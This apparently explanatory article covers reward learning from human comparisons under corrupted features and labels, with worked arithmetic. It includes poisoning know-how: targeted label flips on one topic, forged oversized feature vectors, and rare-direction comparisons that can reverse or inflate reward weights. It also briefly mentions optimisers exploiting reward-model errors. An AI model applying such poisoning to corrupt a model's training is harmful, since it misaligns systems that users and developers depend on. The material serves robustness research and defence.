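# Reward learning from human comparisons when trajectory features are corrupted

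## How a reward is learned from compared trajectories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine towards a goal that nobody has written as a formula. People compare two examples of behaviour and pick the better one. A statistical model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and a learning algorithm then changes the machine's behaviour to raise that score. Engineers have used RLHF on simulated robots, video games and language models, including ChatGPT.

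The person making the choice watches a video or reads a text, while the reward model receives a list of numbers computed from a recording. If the numbers don't match what the person saw, because someone tampered with the recording or a sensor failed, the fitted model represents a preference that nobody holds. The amount of damage depends on how the model is fitted.

### From recording to policy

Reward learning starts with a policy, the rule by which the machine chooses its next action. Running the policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. For a robot, these are joint angles and motor commands; for a language model, they are a prompt and its response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African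 president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer, which was longer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. They could choose a clip, call a tie, or say that they could not compare the two. The database left out pairs they could not compare and stored each remaining pair with the contractor's choice. On the robot tasks, training on 700 such choices nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari was harder, and 5,500 choices gave mixed results.

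Call the two trajectories τ0 and τ1. The label o is +1 if the person preferred τ1 and −1 if the person preferred τ0. An encoder φ converts each trajectory into a feature vector φ(τ), and subtraction gives the difference vector:

x = φ(τ1) − φ(τ0)

A linear reward model learns from the pairs (x, o) and from nothing else.

Once the reward has been learned, an optimiser adjusts the policy to increase it. For language models, a common choice is Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the expected learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model produced by supervised training on human demonstrations. The penalty is needed because learned rewards are imperfect, and an unrestrained optimiser tends to exploit their errors.

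### Fitting the reward

The simplest reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results: r(τ) = θᵀφ(τ). To connect it with human choices, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(o | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−o·θᵀx))

The product θᵀx is the reward of τ1 minus the reward of τ0. The model gives τ1 a 50% chance of being chosen when this difference is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 12% when it is −2. Maximum likelihood fitting is logistic regression on the feature differences x. It finds the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable by maximising the sum of log P(o | x) over all comparisons.

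Suppose there is one feature and 100 comparisons. In each comparison, τ1 has one more unit of the feature, so x = 1, and people chose τ1 73 times. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The log-likelihood is 73·ln σ(θ) + 27·ln σ(−θ), and its slope is 73 − 100·σ(θ). The slope is zero when σ(θ) = 0.73, so θ = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.995. One more unit of the feature therefore multiplies the odds of preference by about 2.7.

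The 27 dissenting choices are not evidence of corruption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the formula as a description of a noisy labeller, and the rate of disagreement determines the size of θ. If all 100 people had chosen τ1, the slope would be positive at every value of θ and the estimate would grow without bound. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) prevents this by capping the length of θ, whereas Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights.

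Real labellers do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under the formula, the chance of a mistaken choice approaches zero as the reward difference grows, but a tired person presses the wrong key at a steady rate however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random. When a language model supplies the labels, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) instead assumes that the model always chooses the trajectory with the higher reward, which does not allow for the 27 dissenters above.

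Adding the same vector to φ(τ0) and φ(τ1) does not change x, so a constant sensor offset does not affect the fit if it enters both trajectories equally. In the formula, o and x appear only as the product o·x. If a storage bug swaps the two trajectories but leaves the label in place, x becomes −x. This has the same effect on the fit as a label flip, in which the human choice is reversed and the trajectories are intact.

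### What the numbers stand for

A person or a network has to determine what φ measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use short Python functions, which a language model writes from a description of the task. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of current rules and the hospital capacity. A person can read such a vector and spot errors, such as a negative hospital capacity.

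Readers can't check features this way when a network learns them itself. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues fed the reward network four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the network learned during training what to extract from them. In a language model, the feature vector is usually an internal state, such as the last hidden state at the end of the text. According to Liu and colleagues, that vector has 768 entries in the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Nobody knows what value a particular entry should have for a given answer, so a reader can't tell by looking at it that it has been altered.

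Zhu and colleagues also assume that φ is fixed and that training changes only the weights θ on top of it. They note that in InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following language model, the reward training could change φ as well. This difference matters for every theorem in the field.

A trajectory of many steps raises another choice, because φ usually applies to a single state and action. One option is to add the step features up:

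φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_H, a_H)

Here H is the number of steps. The sum has the same dimension d as the features of a single step, and the same weights apply to every step. Zhu and colleagues use this form for comparisons of whole trajectories. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) instead concatenate the step features into a vector of dimension H·d, with separate weights for each step. With 50 steps and 10 features per step, the sum has 10 entries and the concatenation has 500. For a language model that answers one prompt with one response, H is 1 and the two forms are the same.

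The same sensor fault affects summed and concatenated features differently. If a sensor drifts during a trajectory of H steps, adding an error of length e to every step in the same direction, the total error has length H·e in the sum. In the concatenated vector, each step's error sits in a separate block, so the total length is √H·e. For 50 steps, that is 50e compared with roughly 7e. Errors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum but not in the concatenation.

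Timing faults do less damage to a sum of step features than to a concatenated vector. If the recorder drops the third of 50 steps, the sum loses one term, while in the concatenated vector every later step moves into the wrong block and is multiplied by the wrong weights. But a sum is harder to audit, because it doesn't show which step was bad.

### Learning from a fixed record

Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons as the policy changed. Theory about corrupted comparisons often assumes offline reinforcement learning instead, where the data already exist and the learner may not try out new policies. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate this restriction with settings such as clinical trials, where a bad experiment hurts patients. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025)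 defines the offline case with human feedback as one in which the learner has only trajectories and preferences collected beforehand. The policies that produced those trajectories are called behaviour policies.

A reward learned from a fixed set of comparisons can be wrong even if none of the data is corrupted. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward only on comparisons from the beginning of training, when play did not include enough of the behavior that mattered. As a result, one of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so it played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

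What was missing is called coverage, which is how well the recorded trajectories span the feature directions that matter for the policies being judged. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, illustrates it by plotting each feature vector as a dot in the plane. Dots scattered in all directions cover the plane, but dots close to a line leave the perpendicular direction almost empty. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ measures how well the data cover the emptiest direction, and it is zero when some direction never occurs.

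A comparison depends on x, the difference between the two feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues describe two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The actions differ only in the second feature, so even a million comparisons of them would leave the weight of the first feature unknown. A policy that chooses only between these two actions doesn't need that weight. But if there is a third action with features (3, 0), the comparisons don't determine whether it is better or worse than the others.

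It is often unrealistic to require the data to cover every direction. A weaker condition requires them to cover only what one target policy does. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner can match any target policy that meets a condition of this kind. In practice, it is hard to know whether the best policy meets it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual coverage coefficient can't be computed exactly from the data because it depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown.

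Longer trajectories are harder to cover. In an example from Jiang and Xie with a single state and two actions, the behaviour policy tosses a coin at every step and the target policy always takes the first action. Half of all recorded steps show the target's action, so individual steps are well covered. Yet over 20 steps, only about one recorded trajectory in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) matches the target's throughout. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) confirms that the gap between covering steps and covering whole trajectories can be exponential. A linear reward eases the problem because the data must then span the feature directions but need not contain the exact sequence.

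What finally counts is the suboptimality gap:

true value of the target policy − true value of the learned policy

The true reward is the one people actually have in mind, which the learner never observes. The gap can stay large even when the learned reward fits the comparisons well. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which the policy that maximises the maximum likelihood reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1, however many clean comparisons are used. A cautious variant, which penalises actions that the data cover poorly, has a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. The fitted reward is accurate along the directions in the data, but the optimiser can choose an action outside them. Judging a training run therefore requires evaluating the policy as well as the reward.

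### Where features can go wrong

Here, feature corruption means that the recorded features differ from those of the trajectory the human judged, whether through an attack or an accident. Some faults that look like corruption do not meet this definition.

Some faults occur before the human sees the trajectory. A dirty camera may blur the footage of a robot, or an attacker may rewrite a model's answer on its way to the labeller. If the labeller sees the same altered version that the database stores, the label and the features agree, because the person judged exactly what was recorded. The comparison may still be poor evidence about how the robot behaves. A mismatch arises when the fault affects only one of the two copies, for example when the labeller sees a complete clip but the log has lost half the frames.

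Features also do not count as corrupted just because the person comparing trajectories cannot see them. The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The team removed this penalty because a viewer cannot see torques in a short clip, but a log of those torques can still be accurate.

The case is clearer when data are corrupted between judgement and storage. Mandal and colleagues assume an attacker who inspects the collected data and then rewrites trajectories, labels or both in a limited share of the comparisons. Accidents can have similar effects, as when a file is truncated, a pair is swapped, or an index error attaches one person's choice to another person's clips. Each of these accidents leaves an honest label on something the labeller did not see. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leaves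 less room for such errors because the labeller compares imagined trajectories by their feature values and the same values are used to fit the reward, although a storage error could still change them after the comparison.

The last source of corruption is the encoder, which can compute wrong numbers from a correctly stored trajectory, perhaps because one sensor reports in different units or because the software cuts off a long answer before the sentence that decided the choice. If the encoder works as designed but leaves out something people care about, the problem is instead a bad choice of features. When φ is fixed, an auditor can tell the two problems apart by recomputing φ on the trajectory the person judged and comparing the result with the record. When a reward network trains its own features, φ changes at every update, so there is no single correct vector to compare against, and the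 auditor can only check the stored text or frames against what the person saw.

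## Deciding which corruption to guard against

No fitting method can protect a reward model against every change to its data. If an attacker can rewrite all the comparisons, the data hold no information about what people prefer. Every defence therefore assumes some limit on the corruption, and a guarantee proved under one limit may give no protection under another.

To choose a limit on corruption, a practitioner has to decide whether the likely cause is an attacker or an accident, and whether the corruption affects the features, the labels or both. The choice also depends on how many comparisons are corrupted, how much each one changes, and what an attacker can see before acting.

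A failing sensor corrupts whatever it happens to record, whereas an attacker can pick the comparisons that matter most. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the comparisons on one topic and reverses all or some of their labels. A defence proved against attackers also covers accidents within the same corruption limit, but one built for random accidents may fail against an attacker.

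Many analyses assume that only the labels are corrupted. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who sees each honest label and may then reverse it, up to a fixed total, while the features stay intact. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defends a similar choice for language models because the developer controls the process that produces prompts and responses, while human preferences stay noisy however many the developer collects. That is reasonable for a company that generated the responses itself and kept them secure, but much less so for a robot, whose features pass through sensors, or for a bought dataset. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the broader assumption that prompts, responses and labels may all shift together.

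Corruption is usually counted by comparison, and each comparison contains two trajectories, so the share of corrupted comparisons can be larger than the share of corrupted trajectories. Suppose one robot in a fleet of 20 has a broken sensor, and each comparison pairs two clips drawn at random from the fleet. Only 5% of the clips are bad, but 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the comparisons contain at least one bad clip. Reusing clips makes this worse, because altering one clip that appears in 40 comparisons corrupts all 40.

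### The ε-contamination assumption

Mandal and colleagues start from a clean dataset of N comparisons. An attacker inspects the whole dataset and rewrites up to εN of the comparisons, changing any or all of τ0, τ1 and o in any way. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.01, the attacker may change up to 100 of them.

The assumption limits only the number of altered comparisons. Each altered comparison counts once, whether the change is a rounding error in one entry, a reversed label, or a rewrite of both trajectories and the label. Honest disagreement, such as the 27 dissenting choices in the earlier example, does not count.

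The maximum length of a forged feature vector depends on which data the attacker can edit. Mandal and colleagues assume that the features of a single step have length at most 1, so the concatenated features of H steps have length at most √H. This limit still holds if the attacker edits stored trajectories and the trainer computes φ afterwards. For 50 steps, the difference between two trajectories' feature vectors then has length at most 2√50, or about 14. An attacker who edits a table of precomputed features can exceed this limit, for example by entering a million. Recomputing the features from the stored trajectories therefore restores the limit, even if it can't undo the forgery.

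Mandal and colleagues call their assumption Huber contamination, but the model that Peter Huber published in 1964 is weaker. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe it as sampling from a mixture:

P = (1 − ε)·D + ε·Q

Here D is the honest distribution and Q is a distribution of outliers that the adversary chooses without seeing the sample. Each data point independently comes from Q with probability ε, so the number of outliers is random and averages εN (*Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints*, 2023). With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.01, the average is 100, but a particular sample might contain 85 outliers or 115.

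The larger difference is that Huber's adversary can't choose which honest data to destroy. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comparisons concern medical questions. An attacker who may rewrite any 100 comparisons can replace every medical one, whereas under Huber's mixture about 99 of the medical comparisons remain unchanged.

Statisticians use the name strong contamination for an adversary who inspects the sample and then replaces up to εN points. Mandal and colleagues assume this kind of adversary. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, studies several agents with separate preferences. It defines the attacker in the same way and uses the standard name, "strong-contamination model". It also requires ε to be below one half. Otherwise, an attacker could make half the data look as if people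 held exactly the opposite preferences, and no learner could tell which half was honest.

In the medical example, very little of this attacker's power comes from seeing the data. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an intermediate adversary who must commit before the sample is drawn but may shift the distribution itself by ε, removing honest data as well as adding outliers. Medical questions make up 1% of the distribution, so this adversary could remove them too.

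Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove a much more general result. If an algorithm withstands an adversary who commits in advance, then running it on a random subsample of a larger dataset lets it perform almost equally well against an adversary who sees the whole dataset and may make the same types of change. In their theorem, the size of the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the number of points the algorithm needs. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 comparisons, that is 10¹² before the other factors. Nobody has that many human comparisons, so a practitioner with a fixed dataset should assume that the attacker has seen it.

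Some attackers can only add comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies this case and leaves label flips to later work. Strong contamination also covers added comparisons. If someone adds 500 forged comparisons to 9,500 honest ones, the forgeries make up 5% of the final 10,000. An attacker with ε = 0.05 could produce the same kind of dataset by starting with 10,000 honest comparisons and replacing 500 of them, chosen at random, with forgeries.

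### Small errors in every comparison

ε-contamination is a poor description of a camera that has slipped by one degree. Every recording changes, so ε is 1 and the theory offers no protection, even though each change is tiny. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of hospitals whose imaging techniques differ slightly, which shifts every tissue image a little without creating outliers. For a clean observation X and its altered version X′, they contrast two limits:

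- contamination: P(X ≠ X′) ≤ ε
- small shifts: E‖X − X′‖ ≤ ε

The ε in the lower line is a distance, so the two values aren't comparable. The lower line also limits only the average distance. An average shift of 0.01 allows every comparison to move by 0.01, or one comparison in 10,000 to move by 100 while the rest stay put. Ruling out the large jump requires a separate cap on each error. *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for models of travel choice, which use the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry.

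Such a cap limits the harm to any one comparison. If the error in x has length at most δ, the reward difference θᵀx changes by at most δ‖θ‖. For δ = 0.1 and ‖θ‖ = 2, the change is at most 0.2, which can move a predicted preference from 50% to 55%. The cap on x must be twice the cap on a single trajectory because the errors in the two trajectories can point in opposite directions.

Defences against outliers, such as discarding suspicious points, may not help with a miscalibrated sensor, which can shift every observation a little. Chao and Dobriban prove that under such shifts the ordinary average is the best possible estimator of a mean under squared loss, and ordinary least squares is the best for prediction in linear regression, even though a single gross outlier can ruin either. Their proof does not cover logistic regression on comparisons, so it gives reason for caution but doesn't settle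 that case.

Random measurement noise is a milder assumption. It also affects every comparison, but the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true features or the label. They do not cancel out as data accumulate. In linear regression with one feature, noise shrinks the fitted weight by the attenuation factor:

variance of the true feature / (variance of the true feature + variance of the noise)

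According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the factor is approximate for logistic regression, and the approximation holds only when the effect is modest or the noise is small.

Comparisons are especially prone to this problem. Subtracting one feature vector from the other cancels a constant offset, but the variances of independent noise in the two trajectories add. Suppose a feature has variance 4 across trajectories and the sensor adds noise of variance 1. For two unrelated trajectories, the difference x has true variance 8 and noise variance 2, so the factor is 0.8. If the trajectories start from the same state and their features have a correlation of 0.75, the true variance of x falls to 2 while the noise variance stays at 2. The factor is then 0.5, so the fitted weight is about half what it should be.

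With several features, the errors can do more than shrink the weights. *MEBoost* (2017) notes that in linear regression, noise in one feature can raise or lower the weights of other features or flip their signs, even if those features are measured perfectly.

Real measurement errors often break the assumption of independence. Mo and colleagues cite research on household surveys in which self-employed people understated their income by as much as 25%, and note that weather and lighting affect video traffic detectors. If a robot's camera fails mainly in the dark, and the robot also behaves differently then, the errors are related to the behaviour and the attenuation formula no longer applies.

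Irrelevant features are a separate problem from corrupted ones. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) distinguishes measurement error from distracting features, which it simulates by adding pure noise dimensions to the robot's state. If the log stores those dimensions accurately, they aren't corrupted, but the reward model may still learn to rely on them.

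### Why a label flip is also a feature attack

Published work on attacks deals mostly with labels, so it helps to know what those results imply for features. The likelihood depends on o and x only through their product z = o·x, which is the feature vector of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one. Flipping the label and swapping the two trajectories each turn z into −z, so they produce the same fit.

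Many language-model datasets store a chosen and a rejected response instead of a label column. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* accordingly describes a label flip as an exchange of the two. In such a dataset, a label flip and a swap of the responses produce the same record.

The argument also holds for nonlinear rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, any reward function r enters the likelihood through o·(r(τ1) − r(τ0)), and either change reverses the sign of this product.

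An attacker who can rewrite the features of K comparisons can therefore match the effect of flipping any K labels, without changing a label. For the same learner and the same number of comparisons, the best attack on features does at least as much damage to the fitted reward as any attack that flips labels.

Even random label errors can make that floor fairly high. Mo and colleagues cite a 1998 simulation in which misrecording 2% of yes-or-no outcomes biased the estimates by 15 to 25%.

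An attacker who can edit features may be able to do much more than one who can only flip labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It proves that, for a simple class of policies, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed vector proportional to the honest feature difference, and that a similar result holds for linear reward models. In the notation used here, one comparison contributes z·σ(−θᵀz) to the gradient of the log-likelihood before the flip and −z·σ(θᵀz) after it. Since σ(−θᵀz) + σ(θᵀz) = 1, the change is exactly −z, whatever θ is. An attacker who can only flip labels is therefore limited to the difference vectors already in the dataset, while one who can edit features can create a vector in a direction that no honest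 comparison contains.

The floor assumes that the attacker can exchange the trajectories. Exchanging them turns x into −x, which moves it by 2‖x‖, so an attacker limited to smaller changes can't imitate a flip. An attacker who controls only one sensor out of ten can't either. The floor also concerns the worst feature attack, so an accidental fault may do less harm than a few well-chosen flips.

The identity between flips and swaps also has exceptions. If labellers tend to pick whichever clip appears on the right, a modeller might add a constant b and use o·(θᵀx + b). A flip then gives −o·θᵀx − o·b, but a swap gives −o·θᵀx + o·b. The two can also have different effects in policy training. Mandal and colleagues assume that τ0 and τ1 come from two behaviour policies, so a swap attributes each trajectory to the wrong policy, but a flip does not.

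A check that examines only the features cannot detect flips, because flips do not change x. Even a swap preserves the length of x and the matrix xxᵀ, which variance-based filtering uses. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, x was always 1 and people chose τ1 73 times. Flipping ten of those 73 labels lowers the fitted weight from 0.995 to ln(63/37) ≈ 0.53 but leaves every recorded feature correct. To find the flips, an auditor has to examine the labels, for example by asking the original labellers to confirm a random sample.

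### Correct features and mistaken people

Some label errors depend on the features even when every feature is recorded correctly. People judge some pairs less reliably than others, for example when two clips look almost alike or when the football that determines which clip is better is barely visible.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this with a function N(τ1, τ2), the probability that the labeller reverses the correct answer for that pair. If N is constant, every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. This is roughly the situation for which *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, was designed. Li and colleagues let N vary. In one version, it increases as the trajectories become more similar:

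N(τ1, τ2) = min(1, 1/‖φ(τ1) − φ(τ2)‖²)

The labeller errs 1% of the time when two clips are a distance of 10 apart, and 25% of the time when they are 2 apart. Below a distance of 1, the formula makes the labeller wrong every time, which is odd because a person who can't tell two clips apart would presumably guess and be right about half the time. Other versions link errors to differences in joint torques, or reverse the labels on the pairs to which the current model assigns the closest rewards.

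ε-contamination covers such errors as long as their number stays below εN, because it makes no assumption about which comparisons are wrong. The allowance needs a margin. If people reverse 10% of 10,000 labels independently, the average is 1,000 but the count can easily reach 1,050, so ε should be nearer 0.11 than 0.10. The price of this generality is that the defence prepares for a malicious choice of errors when the real ones come from tired people looking at similar clips.

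Feature corruption and feature-dependent label error need different repairs. If someone altered a stored trajectory after the human judged it, showing the stored pair to a new labeller produces a label that matches the altered data. If the original labeller erred because the clips were hard to tell apart, a new labeller may well make the same mistake, and longer clips or a better view would help more. Relabelling doesn't fix a broken encoder, because the labeller watches the trajectory itself while the reward model still receives the wrong features.

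Many projects face more than one of these problems. The table gives a starting assumption for four common situations.

| Situation | What can go wrong | Model to assume | What to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-sourced comparisons, with trajectories stored safely | People err more on similar or confusing pairs; a few may lie | Feature-dependent label error; ε-contamination of labels alone if some labellers may be hostile | The share of comparisons handled by any one labeller or group |
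| Robot sensor fault | The sensor fails in some recordings, or drifts or jitters in all of them | ε-contamination of features for occasional failures; bounded changes for drift; random noise for jitter | The share of comparisons with at least one affected clip, and the largest plausible error |
| Compromised data store | An intruder reads the data and rewrites trajectories, features or labels | ε-contamination of features and labels, with an attacker who has seen everything | How many comparisons the intruder could have changed, and whether clean copies exist |
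| Flawed encoder | Intact trajectories produce wrong features | Bounded changes if every input is slightly off; ε-contamination of features if only some inputs fail, such as long answers | The share of comparisons containing those inputs, and the error after recomputing φ with a corrected encoder |

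## Calculating how far corrupted features move the reward

A practitioner who has assumed some corruption can use a short calculation to find how far it can move the fitted reward. The calculation starts with the effect of a single comparison on θ.

### The pull of one comparison

As before, let z = o·x. Differentiating a comparison's log-likelihood, ln P(o | x), with respect to θ gives its pull on the fit:

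(1 − P(o | x))·o·x

The fit settles where all the pulls add up to zero. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons with x = 1, that is at θ ≈ 0.995. Each of the 73 comparisons that favoured τ1 pulls θ up by 0.27, and each of the other 27 pulls it down by 0.73, so the upward and downward pulls each total 19.71.

The first factor, 1 − P(o | x), is the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make, so it never exceeds 1. The second factor grows without limit as the features grow. As shown earlier, a label flip changes the pull by exactly −z, but an attacker who rewrites the features can replace z with a vector of any length. *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) describes the same two dangers, misclassified responses and extreme data points, for logistic regression in general.

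Of the 100 comparisons, 73 favoured τ1. The table shows the fitted weight after changing one of those 73 and leaving the other 99 comparisons intact. The figures are illustrative calculations.

| Change to one comparison | Fitted θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.995 |
| Label flipped | 0.944 |
| x changed from 1 to −14 | 0.35 |
| x changed from 1 to −20 | 0.14 |
| x changed from 1 to −50 | −0.004 |
| x changed from 1 to −100 | −0.012 |
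| x changed from 1 to −1,000 | −0.004 |

The flip leaves 72 choices against 28, so the estimate of θ is ln(72/28) ≈ 0.944. For x = −20, the estimate solves 72 − 99·σ(θ) − 20·σ(20θ) = 0, which gives θ ≈ 0.144.

The sign of the fitted θ is easier to find than its size because it matches the sign of the sum of the z values. At θ = 0 the model gives every choice a probability of one half, so the slope of the log-likelihood is half that sum. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the fitted θ is positive if this slope is positive and negative if it is negative. In the clean data the sum is 73 − 27 = 46. Replacing an x of 1 with −s lowers the sum by 1 + s, so corrupting one comparison reverses the sign if s is greater than 45. Each label flip lowers the sum by 2, so an attacker who can only flip labels needs 24 flips to reverse the sign.

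A cap on the features forces the attacker to forge more comparisons, but not many. Under the limit that Mandal and colleagues assume, x can't exceed about 14 for trajectories of 50 steps. Each forged comparison then lowers the sum by up to 15, so four are enough to reverse its sign.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with features +1 and −1. It picks the first with θ = 0.995, from the clean fit, and the second with θ = −0.004, from the corrupted fit. If the clean fit is correct, the policy loses 2 × 0.995 ≈ 1.99 in true reward each time it picks the second action.

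A penalty for deviating from the reference policy can reduce this effect. If the reference policy takes each action half the time, the optimal policy under the penalty has odds between the two actions equal to the exponential of their reward difference divided by the penalty strength. With a strength of 0.1, the corrupted reward lowers the probability of the better action only from 50% to 48%. But many trainers first rescale rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The reward difference between the two actions then becomes 2, however small θ was, and the policy picks the worse action almost every time.

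Accidental corruption follows the same formula, and its effect depends on which choice the person made. Suppose a sensor reports one comparison in the wrong unit, multiplying x by 20. If the person chose τ1, the model gives that choice a probability near 1, so the comparison barely affects θ, which becomes 0.981, about what it would be without the comparison. If the same fault hits one of the 27 comparisons in which the person chose the other trajectory, θ falls to 0.17.

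### Large vectors and unusual directions

In the last rows of the table, a pull without limit does not produce a weight without limit, because the forged choice becomes more probable as θ turns negative, and its pull fades. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, prove that adding severe outliers to a dataset can make the logistic estimate break down to zero but never sends it to infinity. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, call this implosion and report another result from the 2002 paper, that with p features, 2p outliers can make the weight vector arbitrarily short. For a reward with ten features, that is 20 corrupted comparisons, regardless of how many honest ones there are.

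Corruption can do harm by shrinking a weight, even if the weight keeps its sign. Suppose people also care about a second feature, with a weight of 0.5 fitted from separate, clean comparisons. Before the corruption, one unit of the first feature added more reward than one unit of the second. A single x of −20 cuts the first weight to 0.14, so the policy then gives up a unit of the first feature to gain a unit of the second.

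Penalties that remove weak features make the effect of corruption worse. Chi and Scott added 5 and then 10 outliers to a problem with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, and fitted it with the lasso, a penalty that sets small weights to exactly zero. The outliers shrank the relevant feature's weight, which quickly became hard to distinguish from the noise. In a reward model, such a penalty could remove the feature that people cared about.

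Larger simulations show similar damage. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) greatly enlarged the outliers' features and flipped the labels of those in one class. As the number of features grew, the error rate of ordinary logistic regression reached nearly 100%, so it had learned almost the opposite of the truth. *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) tested 100 observations with 100 or 200 features. In the contaminated observations, it replaced the ten features that mattered with values around 20, and the lasso's performance fell sharply. An existing robust method based on trimming often had larger errors than the lasso.

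The 100 comparisons suggest one reason. At x = −20, the forged comparison is the least probable under the fitted model, and dropping it brings θ back to ln(72/27) ≈ 0.98. At x = −50, the fit has moved so far that the forged choice has a fitted probability of 55%, higher than any honest choice, so dropping the least probable comparison removes an honest one. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) also warns that a point with corrupted features is hard to recognise from its likelihood alone.

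A comparison can also have high leverage, meaning a strong pull on the fitted reward, because its direction is rare. For small changes, the movement of θ is roughly

change in θ ≈ H⁻¹ · (change in total pull), where H = Σ P(1 − P)·xxᵀ

H measures how strongly the data constrain each weight. In the example, H = 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.71, so flipping one label should change θ by about −1/19.71 ≈ −0.051. The exact change is −0.050. For x = −20 the approximation is poor and predicts a negative weight, but the true weight is still positive, at 0.14.

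In a direction that the data barely cover, H is close to zero, and a vector of ordinary length can do a lot of damage. Suppose the trajectories have a second feature that never differs within an honest pair, and an attacker changes one of the comparisons won by τ1 to x = (0, 1). No other comparison affects the second weight, so it keeps growing unless something else stops it. If the trainer caps the length of θ at 5, the second weight reaches about 4.9, five times the weight that the other 99 comparisons support for the first feature. Croux and colleagues' result doesn't help here, because the honest data never determined the second weight. A penalty of ½‖θ‖² holds the second weight to 0.40 while the first is still 0.93.

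A language model's features are internal states that change during training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula still gives the exact size of the update at the final linear layer. For the layers below, it gives an upper bound, provided their output changes smoothly with their parameters. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs sorted by subject, reasoning pairs had the smallest feature differences and received the weakest updates. For example, a correct program and one with a single fatal error can have nearly the same features.

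Xie and colleagues divide each comparison's contribution by the length of its feature difference, measured relative to a running average. With 80,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. But in one of their four set-ups, accuracy on chat pairs fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

They didn't test corrupted features, but the arithmetic suggests that this weighting would reduce the effect of large forgeries. In the 100-comparison example, it limits the pull of x = −50 to 1, and θ falls only to ln(71/28) ≈ 0.93. The weighting has a drawback when sensors are noisy, because two nearly identical trajectories count as much as any other pair, even though most of their recorded difference may be noise.

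### Random noise in the features

Random noise in the features can move the learned reward even when no single comparison is extreme. Statisticians call this problem errors in variables. The attenuation factor introduced earlier, denoted λ, is signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance).

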